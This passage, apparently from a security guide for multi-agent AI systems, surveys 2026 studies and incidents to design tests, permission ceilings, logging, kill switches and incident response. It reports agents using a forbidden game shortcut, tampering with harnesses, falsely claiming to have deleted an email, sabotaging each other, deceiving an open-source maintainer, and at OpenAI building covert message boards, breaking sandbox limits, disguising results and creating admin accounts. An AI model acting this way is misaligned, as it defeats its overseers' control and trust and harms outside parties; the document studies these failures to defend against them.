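An agent that cannot change anything about itself will keep repeating its mistakes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), models proposed limited edits to certain parts of their own harness, and a test determined which edits were kept. Success rates rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

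In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for their own future behaviour, but software that the agents could not edit decided which rules would last. When possible, this software tested a new rule by replaying up to three past failures and two cases with results worth protecting. It kept the rule if the result of at least one past failure improved by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured result fell by that much. When replay was impossible or inconclusive, it used a weaker test on later sessions.

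The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the software kept 1,244. Of the 383 that it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the original problem but damaged something that worked before. An agent that checked only whether its rules fixed the original problem would have kept all 211.

Average task scores rose modestly in all 16 comparisons with unmodified agents, but only two of the increases were statistically clear, and the runs cost 1.72 times as much. Rules that passed individually could also do harm in combination. In one series, the modified agent went from 0.017 ahead to 0.016 behind as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The tests measured performance, so a rule that improved results by breaking a company policy could have passed.

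*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind that occurred without an adversary. An agent playing Factorio, a game about building factories, found a forbidden way to get resources. It used the shortcut despite an instruction not to cheat, then saved it as a skill for later use.

Changes to the harness carry a similar risk. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a model to inspect published records from five self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one edit as breaking an integrity rule in 18 to 85 percent of iterations, depending on the system. The rules covered access limits and other matters, such as recording scores accurately. The rates are approximate, because in a separate test the same model missed a quarter of the planted bad edits and flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones.

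### Expiry and rollback of saved skills

Saved skills can become outdated as software and tasks change. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) monitors specialised skills on fixed tasks and retires one if its success rate stays well below its rate when the system admitted it. This check would not remove the Factorio shortcut, which might keep working perfectly. An expiry date would remove it, although the agent could discover and save it again.

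Rollback restores an earlier version of a skill, but someone has to notice the bad skill first. Removing it doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it, and other skills may have been built on it. Prime Agent records the reason for each edit and its intended effect, and agents can't rewrite its base instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends logging every addition, revision, merger, split and removal, which would help the company find skills built on the bad one. The company should exclude permissions from rollback, or restoring an old skill could also restore a permission that it has withdrawn.

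### Which changes to allow

Asking the model to guard its own files is a poor way to separate good changes from bad ones. In the OpenClaw tests, the researchers told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before editing its memory or instructions. The success rate of harmful edits fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the rate for legitimate edits fell from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 13.2 percent, depending on the model. An owner who was present could presumably have approved some of the blocked legitimate edits.

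Software can sort an agent's changes by what they affect. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a design in which the agent may propose a memory, but the harness stores it as trusted only if it fits a fixed format that excludes commands, permissions and instructions to carry out later. This check doesn't catch false facts that fit the format.

For permissions, Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling B that the user fixes when granting authority. If the system proposes a new set of active permissions, the agent receives

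P = P(proposed) ∩ B.

Suppose Operator's ceiling covers deployment to a test server and the public web server, but Operator starts with permission for only the test server. After 50 successful deployments, the harness adds the web server. Even if Operator had falsified its results, it could not gain permissions beyond those two. The guarantee assumes that the enforcement point checks every action, assesses its effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. The grant also lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often these suspensions would interrupt useful work.

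These designs suggest the following division for the four-agent company:

| Change | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| An agent gives up a permission | The agent |
| An agent records a fact | Software that checks the format and keeps the source |
| An agent revises its own skills or working notes | Tests that it can't edit, repeated on all its active skills together |
| An agent gains a permission below its ceiling | Software, using evidence the agent didn't produce |
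| An agent's skill passes to another agent | A person |
| An agent gets a new tool, a new credential or a higher ceiling | A person |
| Someone changes the enforcement point, approval rules, required tests or logs | A person, through an account that no agent can use |

Letting Builder revise its own skills breaks one of the 4 self-checks. The risk is tolerable if every skill runs with only the permissions Builder has for its current task. If Operator loaded a skill that Builder had revised, the skill would run with Operator's permissions, and Builder could influence deployments and external email. The 12 checks between agents should therefore stay strict, and a person should review any skill before another agent uses it. Tests can handle the routine revisions, which may be numerous. The agents in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment proposed an average of 144 rules per run.

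## Testing the agents together

Tests of Builder's skills show how Builder behaves but not what happens when its work reaches Operator, so the company also has to test the four agents together.

### Why separate passes are not enough

An agent that recognises a false document when it reads it directly may accept the same falsehood in another agent's summary. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this with a store of files about fictional people and events. They planted forged files alongside the genuine record and asked 180 questions. In Claude Code, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer once when it read the files itself. It gave the forged answer 75 times when a sub-agent running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read them instead, and never when the sub-agent also ran on Opus 5.

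Testing only the orchestrator would have missed the problem. Haiku gave the forged answer to 136 questions when tested alone, which would have given some warning, but 18 of the system's 75 errors were on questions that Haiku had answered correctly by itself. Each arrangement answered each question only once, so chance may explain some of the 18. The effect also depends on the kind of forgery. With a different kind, the orchestrator in OpenAI's Codex gave the forged answer to 172 questions when it read the files itself, so delegation could not add many more errors.

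Permissions can also be harmless separately and harmful together, as Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves formally. Let cl(A) be everything a system can do if it starts with the set of capabilities A. Suppose u₁ is querying the customer database, u₂ is sending external email, and f is leaking a record to a stranger, which requires both. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

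Analyst has u₁ and Operator has u₂, so each passes a check for f when tested alone, but they fail it when tested together. Spera, who works for the vendor Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the checking method, acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The combinations seem to be common. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities at once.

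*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) compares the problem to feature interaction in ordinary software, where parts that work separately can behave incorrectly when combined. Engineers respond by testing combinations. The company's eight permissions form 28 pairs, so the company can test them all. A company with 1,000 permissions would have 499,500 pairs and would need its reach map to choose which ones to test.

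### A test plan

The company first builds a copy of the whole system, with the same models, harness, permissions and enforcement points. The copy has invented customers and its own credentials, and its mail server stores outgoing email without delivering it. A few customer records contain unique marker values, so a tester can search for those values in everything that leaves the copy.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
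|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | Replaces one agent's model with a program that requests a long list of forbidden actions | Services carry out only what the agent's current task allows |
| Altered and replayed messages | Changes, repeats, shortens, delays or withholds a message | Logs show no action based on a bad message and no action carried out twice |
| Hostile content | Puts a harmless but unauthorised request into each source of outside text | No marked value leaves the copy, and nobody's request but the user's takes effect |
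| Ordinary task with a fault | Removes a file, withdraws a permission or makes a tool time out | Nothing outside the task changes, and the agent finishes or asks a person for help |
| Attempted change to settings | Tries to write to every authority-setting item from every agent's account | Every protected item is the same before and after |

The first test replaces one agent with a program that keeps the agent's credentials and connections. Safin and colleagues did much the same when they replaced their Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The test assumes that an injection has already succeeded, so the tester doesn't have to write a convincing one. The company should replace each of the four agents in turn, and then each of the six pairs, because a single hostile text could mislead two agents.

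The hostile content test has to cover every entry point on the company's map: mail, web pages, customers' records and the software packages that Builder installs.

In the last test, each of the four agents tries to change each of the seven kinds of authority-setting item, which makes at least 28 attempts. Only Builder's change to its own skills should succeed. This test and the compromised-agent test check ordinary software, which should give the same result every time, so the company needs to repeat them only when something changes. The hostile content and faulty task tests need many runs because their results depend on what the models do.

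### Checking that a fault took effect

Injecting a fault tests an agent only if the fault reaches it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents with missing tools, timeouts, changed formats and corrupted results. Two of these four types of fault took effect in only 71 and 74 percent of trials. Both applied to a particular tool, so they had no effect if the agent never called it. The company should count only the runs in which its logs record the fault.

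The test should also run each task without the fault, because some tasks fail anyway. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that changes one tool response and keeps the rest constant, so that a developer can attribute a difference between two runs to that response. After a fix, the developer repeats the same fault to see whether the failure is gone.

The same fault can lead to the same wrong answer for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may or may not see the facts later in the run. Suppose a corrupted message tells Analyst that an order has shipped. If Analyst then looks up the order, sees that it hasn't shipped and still tells the customer that it has, the model failed to use the evidence. If Analyst had no way to look up the order, the company needs to provide one.

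### Measuring effects

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it did what it should. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guidance, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database. For the four-agent company, the tester compares the customer database, stored outgoing mail, deployed software, settings and running background jobs before and after each run.

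Testing the agents together is especially important because some errors raise no alarm. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while disrupting the messages between them, and matched the disrupted runs with clean ones. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when part of a message's content was missing. When the final handover of evidence never arrived, none of the failures was silent. Messages with missing content therefore deserve more of the company's test runs than messages that never arrive.

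Teams with a second route for the evidence succeeded in 53 percent of the disrupted runs, compared with about 3 percent for teams without one. But a second route is also another channel, so a company that adds one for reliability has to recalculate reach.

The company has to report both the security results and how many legitimate tasks the agents completed, because a system that refused every request would never leak anything. It should also record attempts that an enforcement point blocked. These count as passes because nothing happened, but a rise in their number shows that the models have become easier to mislead and that security depends more on the enforcement point.

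### What attack tests leave out

As of September 2026, 92 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry were failures that involved no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent to see how well an existing benchmark covers such failures. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, and in every case an attacker has placed an instruction in a tool's output.

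The registry distinguishes 12 kinds of system. Kumar and colleagues map InjecAgent's 1,054 cases to three of them: 434 resemble enterprise assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None covers multi-agent systems or stored memory, which are separate categories in the registry. None involves an expired password or a half-finished database update either.

Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap with tests that change workload, stored state, permissions and recovery, without any text from an attacker. The company could send Analyst twice its usual number of questions, leave a partly updated record from a crashed run, withdraw Builder's write permission halfway through a task, or make a backup fail to restore. In each case, the tester checks whether an agent works around the problem by using a credential or deleting something without authorisation, as the agent at PocketOS did.

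The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Real harm occurred in 38 percent of the records, but that share mostly reflects what people choose to publish. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 records, only 5 of which involved real harm. The other 202 records cover attacks seen in use and failures with no adversary, and 179 of them involved real harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, excluding those from the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share with real harm from 24 to 40 percent.

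Kumar and colleagues also declare a commercial interest, because their employer sells agent-security products and they chose which reports to include and how to classify them. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels. These limitations don't weaken the comparison with InjecAgent much, because anyone can check that all of InjecAgent's cases start with an attacker.

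### Agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a less controlled test from February 2026. The test used six agents set up with OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, storage and virtual machines, could run any command and could edit their own instructions. They talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail.

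| What happened between agents | Design flaw | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| An agent followed rules in a document that an outsider could edit, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the document with another agent unprompted | An outsider could write to an authority-setting item | Load only a fixed copy that the owner has approved |
| Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other continued for about an hour | No limit on messages or time | A budget and an expiry time for each task |
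| An agent took its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code | The shared channel did not make the sender clear to the model | Have the harness label each message with a verified sender |
| Two agents rejected a false claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, but checked it by asking one of those accounts | Both relied on the same source of proof | Confirm through a separate channel |

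A test that checked only the decision would have passed both agents in the last row. They were right to reject the claim, but each treated the other's agreement as further support, and they would probably have rejected it even if the theft had been real.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent said it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner then found the email still in the mailbox. Another, after a warning from a fellow agent, said it would stop complying with a certain researcher's file requests. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in its memory, so the agent might have complied with the next request.

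Some attacks failed. One agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast hostile instructions to others, including more than 14 variations of one approach. But Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses rather than measuring how often attacks succeed, and they did not record every failed attempt. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through channels like Discord. Their results show what can go wrong in a loosely protected system, and a company that follows the advice should have fewer of these problems.

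### Conflicts and shared mistakes

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Nobody told them about each other. In 120 runs per model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although some agents locked the others out first. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

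Each task was ordinary on its own, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the flaw. The design gave three agents with incompatible tasks administrator rights over the same machine. Those rights let each agent remove the others' access, which breaks the rule that no agent may write to anything that determines another agent's authority.

In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 runs, and groups running on the other models in only 17 to 36 percent. If a company relies on its agents to correct each other, Analyst may therefore know that a request looks wrong and still fail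 to persuade the rest.

The agents also tended to make the same choices. In one group of 30, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. A limit on each agent's requests would have kept the queue usable. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. The four-agent company will have less of that variety if it runs all its agents on one model.

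### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the company runs its test copy 300 times on typical tasks and finds no failures. If every run fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

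If a company tests its agents together n times and sees no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the company therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, or 10 failures a day if it runs 1,000 tasks daily.

| Clean, independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
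| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 1,100,000 | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

A company might tolerate ten badly worded emails a day, but not ten deleted databases. It can't realistically run enough tests for the worst outcomes, so it does better to withdraw the permissions that make them possible. If an injected fault takes effect in only 71 percent of 300 runs, only 213 runs are useful, and the limit rises to 1.4 percent.

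The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test, so 300 harmless results with ordinary mail are little help in estimating a determined attacker's chances of success.

The calculation is unreliable for connected agents because their failures are rarely independent. Suppose that on one day in 100, a false note gets into the shared folder and causes all 1,000 of that day's tasks to fail. The average failure rate is still 1 percent. But if the company does all 300 test runs on one day, it has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures, compared with 4.9 percent if the runs were independent.

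Repeating the same tasks causes a similar problem, since a model that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of times each task appears and ρ measures how alike the results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit is between 5 and 6 percent. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30.

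The company can make its runs more independent by varying the tasks and restoring the database, repository, shared folder, agents' memory and package cache before each one. It should count a run of the whole team as one run, however many messages the agents exchange. But restoring everything hides failures that build up over time, such as a bad note that agents keep copying, so some tests should continue for days without a reset. Each of those tests also counts as one run.

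### Limits on the tests themselves

A test can harm people who are not part of it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

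AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents had not escaped from their sandbox. Nobody had told them to avoid real people, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

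The 10 runs make up 8 percent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on the live internet offering to work with others on the same exercise, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left, even though the runs were supposed to be separate.

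AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test access to the internet. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within its intended scope. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, so the problem extends beyond AISI's procedures.

The company's test copy should have no route to real customers, live systems or the open internet, and each run can have a limit on time, spending and messages. Reader can browse saved copies of web pages, but the four agents will then miss some of the unexpected things they could meet on the live web. If the company needs to test those too, it can open a short list of sites for a few runs, watched by someone who can stop them.

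## Detecting, stopping and reconstructing an incident

People can stop an agent only after they notice something is wrong, and can repair the damage only after they work out what the agents did. In the four-agent company, the harm may appear in an email that Operator sends, when the cause was a message Reader received hours earlier. An investigator has to trace the email back through every agent that passed the message on.

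### What to record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which can be of three kinds. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a hostile web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. An incident often involves several of these. If a web page gets an agent to send out private data, the page is a contextual factor, and the lack of any check on incoming text is a system factor.

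To test such explanations, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack the most revealing material, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore want the companies that build and run agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

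When several agents work together, the log entry for each action needs to include the agent that acted, its credential, the request that started the task, the messages and files the agent had received, the tool call, its effect, and the settings in force at the time. These settings include the versions of the model, its instructions and its permissions.

Suppose the four-agent company accepts returns for 30 days. One morning, someone emails the company claiming that the period is now 90 days. That afternoon, customer 4471 phones about returning a 60-day-old purchase, and the company wrongly agrees to take it back.

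| Line | Agent and credential | Originating request | Received | Tool call | Effect | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (09:10) | Reader, key R | Email 881 | Nothing yet | Read mailbox | Opens email 881 | Version 12 |
| 2 (09:11) | Reader, key R | Email 881 | Email 881 | Send message | M1 goes to Builder | Version 12 |
| 3 (09:14) | Builder, key B | Email 881 | M1 | Write file | Returns policy becomes version 8 | Version 12 |
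| 4 (14:02) | Analyst, token 301 | Phone call 52 | Clerk's question | Query database | Reads the customer's orders | Version 12 |
| 5 (14:03) | Analyst, token 301 | Phone call 52 | **Missing** | Send message | M2 goes to Operator | Version 12 |
| 6 (14:04) | Operator, token 302 | Phone call 52 | M2 | Send email | Customer learns that the return is accepted | Version 12 |

The investigator starts with the email on line 6 and follows M2 back to line 5, where the trail ends. The missing entry is "returns policy, version 8", which the harness added to Analyst's context just before Analyst wrote M2. Without that entry, Analyst seems to have invented the 90 days. The company might then spend a week adjusting the model while the false policy stays in the shared folder. The originating request doesn't help the investigator, because Analyst was working on the phone call.

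If the missing entry were in the log, the trail would continue to line 3, then to M1 and the email. The company could also search forwards for every other answer based on version 8 to find the other customers it has misinformed. This entry is easy to omit because only the shared folder connects Builder to Analyst.

A shared credential can also make it harder to trace an action to its source. If all four agents used one key, the file server could record that someone with the key changed the policy, but not which agent it was.

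The agents must not be able to edit the log. They should not be able to read it either, or it becomes another channel between them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose a monitor that receives copies of the agents' actions through a one-way connection and never writes to storage that the agents can access. They report no test results for this design.

Many organisations cannot yet do this kind of tracing. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Eighty-four percent said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

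Respondents assessed themselves, and nobody seems to have checked their answers against their logs. The 49 percent figure probably overestimates how many could reconstruct an incident like the one in the table. An organisation may have a record of every action and still be unable to connect one agent's action with text from another.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to the spring. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox to keep the runs separate. But the sandboxes downloaded software packages through a shared service, Artifactory, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential, which also let them write files.

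On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the package service Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. Over the following weeks, some agents exploited software flaws to get past their limits and into other systems, and some tried to disguise how they got their results.

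| Date in 2026 | What happened | Boundary that failed | Measure that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first note | Separation between runs | A read-only credential and a separate package store for each run |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | The link between research staff and security staff | A rule that unplanned contact between runs counts as a security incident |
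| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board, but they let the run continue | The decision to stop | A pause until someone shows that the alert is harmless |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use made the service fail; OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Limits on what runs could do to a shared service | A limit on each run's requests, and an alarm for unexpected writes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt service | The check before restarting | An attempt to pass a harmless marker from one run to another |
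| 8 July | Agents created a new message board in the rebuilt service | Separation between runs, again | A package store that no run can change, even indirectly |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests | Separation between old and new runs | Shared storage that later runs cannot read, and an automatic halt |

OpenAI had its first warning about 54 days before it stopped the tests. According to SiliconANGLE, agents also used an outside wiki to communicate in May and June, and a moderator of the wiki spotted the traffic. OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question, which may explain why it did not treat the separate warnings together as an incident. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or what the communication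 meant.

Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, based on a talk by OpenAI researchers, reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. But these measures addressed the ways agents had previously misused the service, and they did not stop the new message board, which used a different mechanism. Agents could post on it with only the permission needed to install packages.

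Rebuilding the service also did not undo what the models had learned. The agents that created the new message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. A company that restores a shared folder after an incident has the same problem if its agents have saved the bad practice in their memory or skills.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different model found key material that earlier activity had left in readable shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

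### What METR found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the report, which focuses on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

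More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. They developed rules for claiming work and for telling one another to wait or stop. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. The agents reached some goals they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

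Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the activity, but any agent with another reason to use the shared service could still have done so.

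METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but they were so long that it had to rely heavily on other AI agents to analyse them, and it warns that these were often unreliable. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and the timestamps are reconstructions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes, so it does not confirm or dispute OpenAI's account of them.

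### Whether communication was the problem

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. It trains its models to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them. It believes the habit of using improvised channels grew out of this training. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

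Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents is evidence for OpenAI's view, since those agents shared notes through a database that Anthropic had intended as a communication channel. In OpenAI's tests, the agents were supposed to work independently, so there was no reason for an agent to see text from another run.

Still, METR's findings show that communication made this incident much worse. When one agent found a credential or method, hundreds could use it. A company can accept OpenAI's argument and also treat every unplanned channel as a fault to fix, even if its messages have been harmless so far.

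Detection is also easier because an unplanned channel should carry no traffic. Nobody could have read 70,000 messages and files as they arrived, but software could have counted entries in the package store that matched no known package and raised an alarm after a handful.

### OpenAI's later measures

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, required stronger isolation and restricted network access. By October, it had moved frontier training into an offline environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries, including by trying to communicate between isolated tasks. The company also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.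 That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt its output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and refuses if someone has stopped it. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are cached. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

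This design works because an agent cannot choose its next action without its model, but a command already running may still finish. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. Even a notice that the block succeeded does not confirm that execution stopped, so developers have to check the state of the task and the tool records.

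A 35-second halt would have helped greatly in an incident that lasted for weeks, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. For actions that quick, the company has to rely on permissions, delayed deletion and backups.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the harness and instructions from its commercial products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own results, and it developed the tests after studying this incident, so they are weaker evidence about the next one, which may be different.

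### Why stopping one agent is not enough

Suppose the four-agent company discovers at 15:00 that Builder has been following a stranger's instructions since 09:14. Someone shuts Builder down at once, but work it has already handed on may continue.

| What Builder left behind | What happens next | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A request in Operator's queue | Operator deploys the software | Refusing every request from the affected task |
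| A helper agent with its own token | The helper keeps working | Revoking all tokens derived from Builder's |
| A scheduled job | The job runs that night | Suspending jobs created since 09:14 |
| A false policy in the shared folder | Analyst uses it the next day | Closing the folder to all agents |
| A saved skill | The next copy of Builder loads it | Restoring the skills from before 09:14 |

The events at OpenAI show how far delegated work can spread. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Shutting down the coordinator would not have recalled those assignments. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the board, so the group could continue without a leading member.

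### The order of response

The company should first stop new actions by having the enforcement points refuse new tool calls from Builder and from every task that has received its text. If the log doesn't show which tasks those are, the company should block all deployments and external email until it knows more. This will delay replies to customers, but that is less harmful than sending them false information.

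Stopping every agent involved in an incident can take longer than expected. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models involved. It later found another copy with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A company needs a current list of its running agents, including helpers and test copies, before an incident begins.

The broker cancels Builder's token and every token derived from it, which requires a record of which token came from which. Some services check a token's signature without checking with the broker that the token is still valid, so they will accept a cancelled token until it expires. If tokens last five minutes, the company has to wait five minutes to be sure the cancelled ones no longer work.

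Revocation also misses any credential an agent has created for itself. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A company must also replace any token-signing key that an agent may have obtained.

The company should block the agents from both reading and writing to the shared folder, code repository, package cache, message queues and their own memory, because any of these may contain text or keys that would restart the problem. OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

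After stopping the agents, staff should preserve evidence by copying the storage, logs, queued messages and each agent's context before they clean anything. Stopping the agents comes first because the harm may continue during the copying. But the steps before copying should destroy as little as possible, so pausing a machine is better than deleting it. OpenAI's developer guide adds that software should not automatically retry a blocked task, and that someone should compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

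Preserved files helped show that OpenAI and Hugging Face were dealing with the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating its own break-in.

**Restore.** The company has to restore its systems to a point before the first bad change, which may be long before the first alert. In the returns example, a backup from noon would bring back the false policy, because Builder wrote it at 09:14. Logs have to go back that far too. OpenAI's timeline begins with a file that an agent wrote on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, it could not have established that starting point. Someone also has to contact the customers who received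 wrong answers.

Before the agents resume, the company recalculates their reach to include the channels it has just discovered. It should also test the result by having one agent, using only ordinary permissions, try to leave a harmless marker where another can find it. On 7 July, a search for the old message board would have found nothing, because the rebuild had erased it, even if agents could still communicate by another route. The company can then restore permissions one task at a time, starting with the tasks where mistakes are easiest to undo.

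### Automating the response

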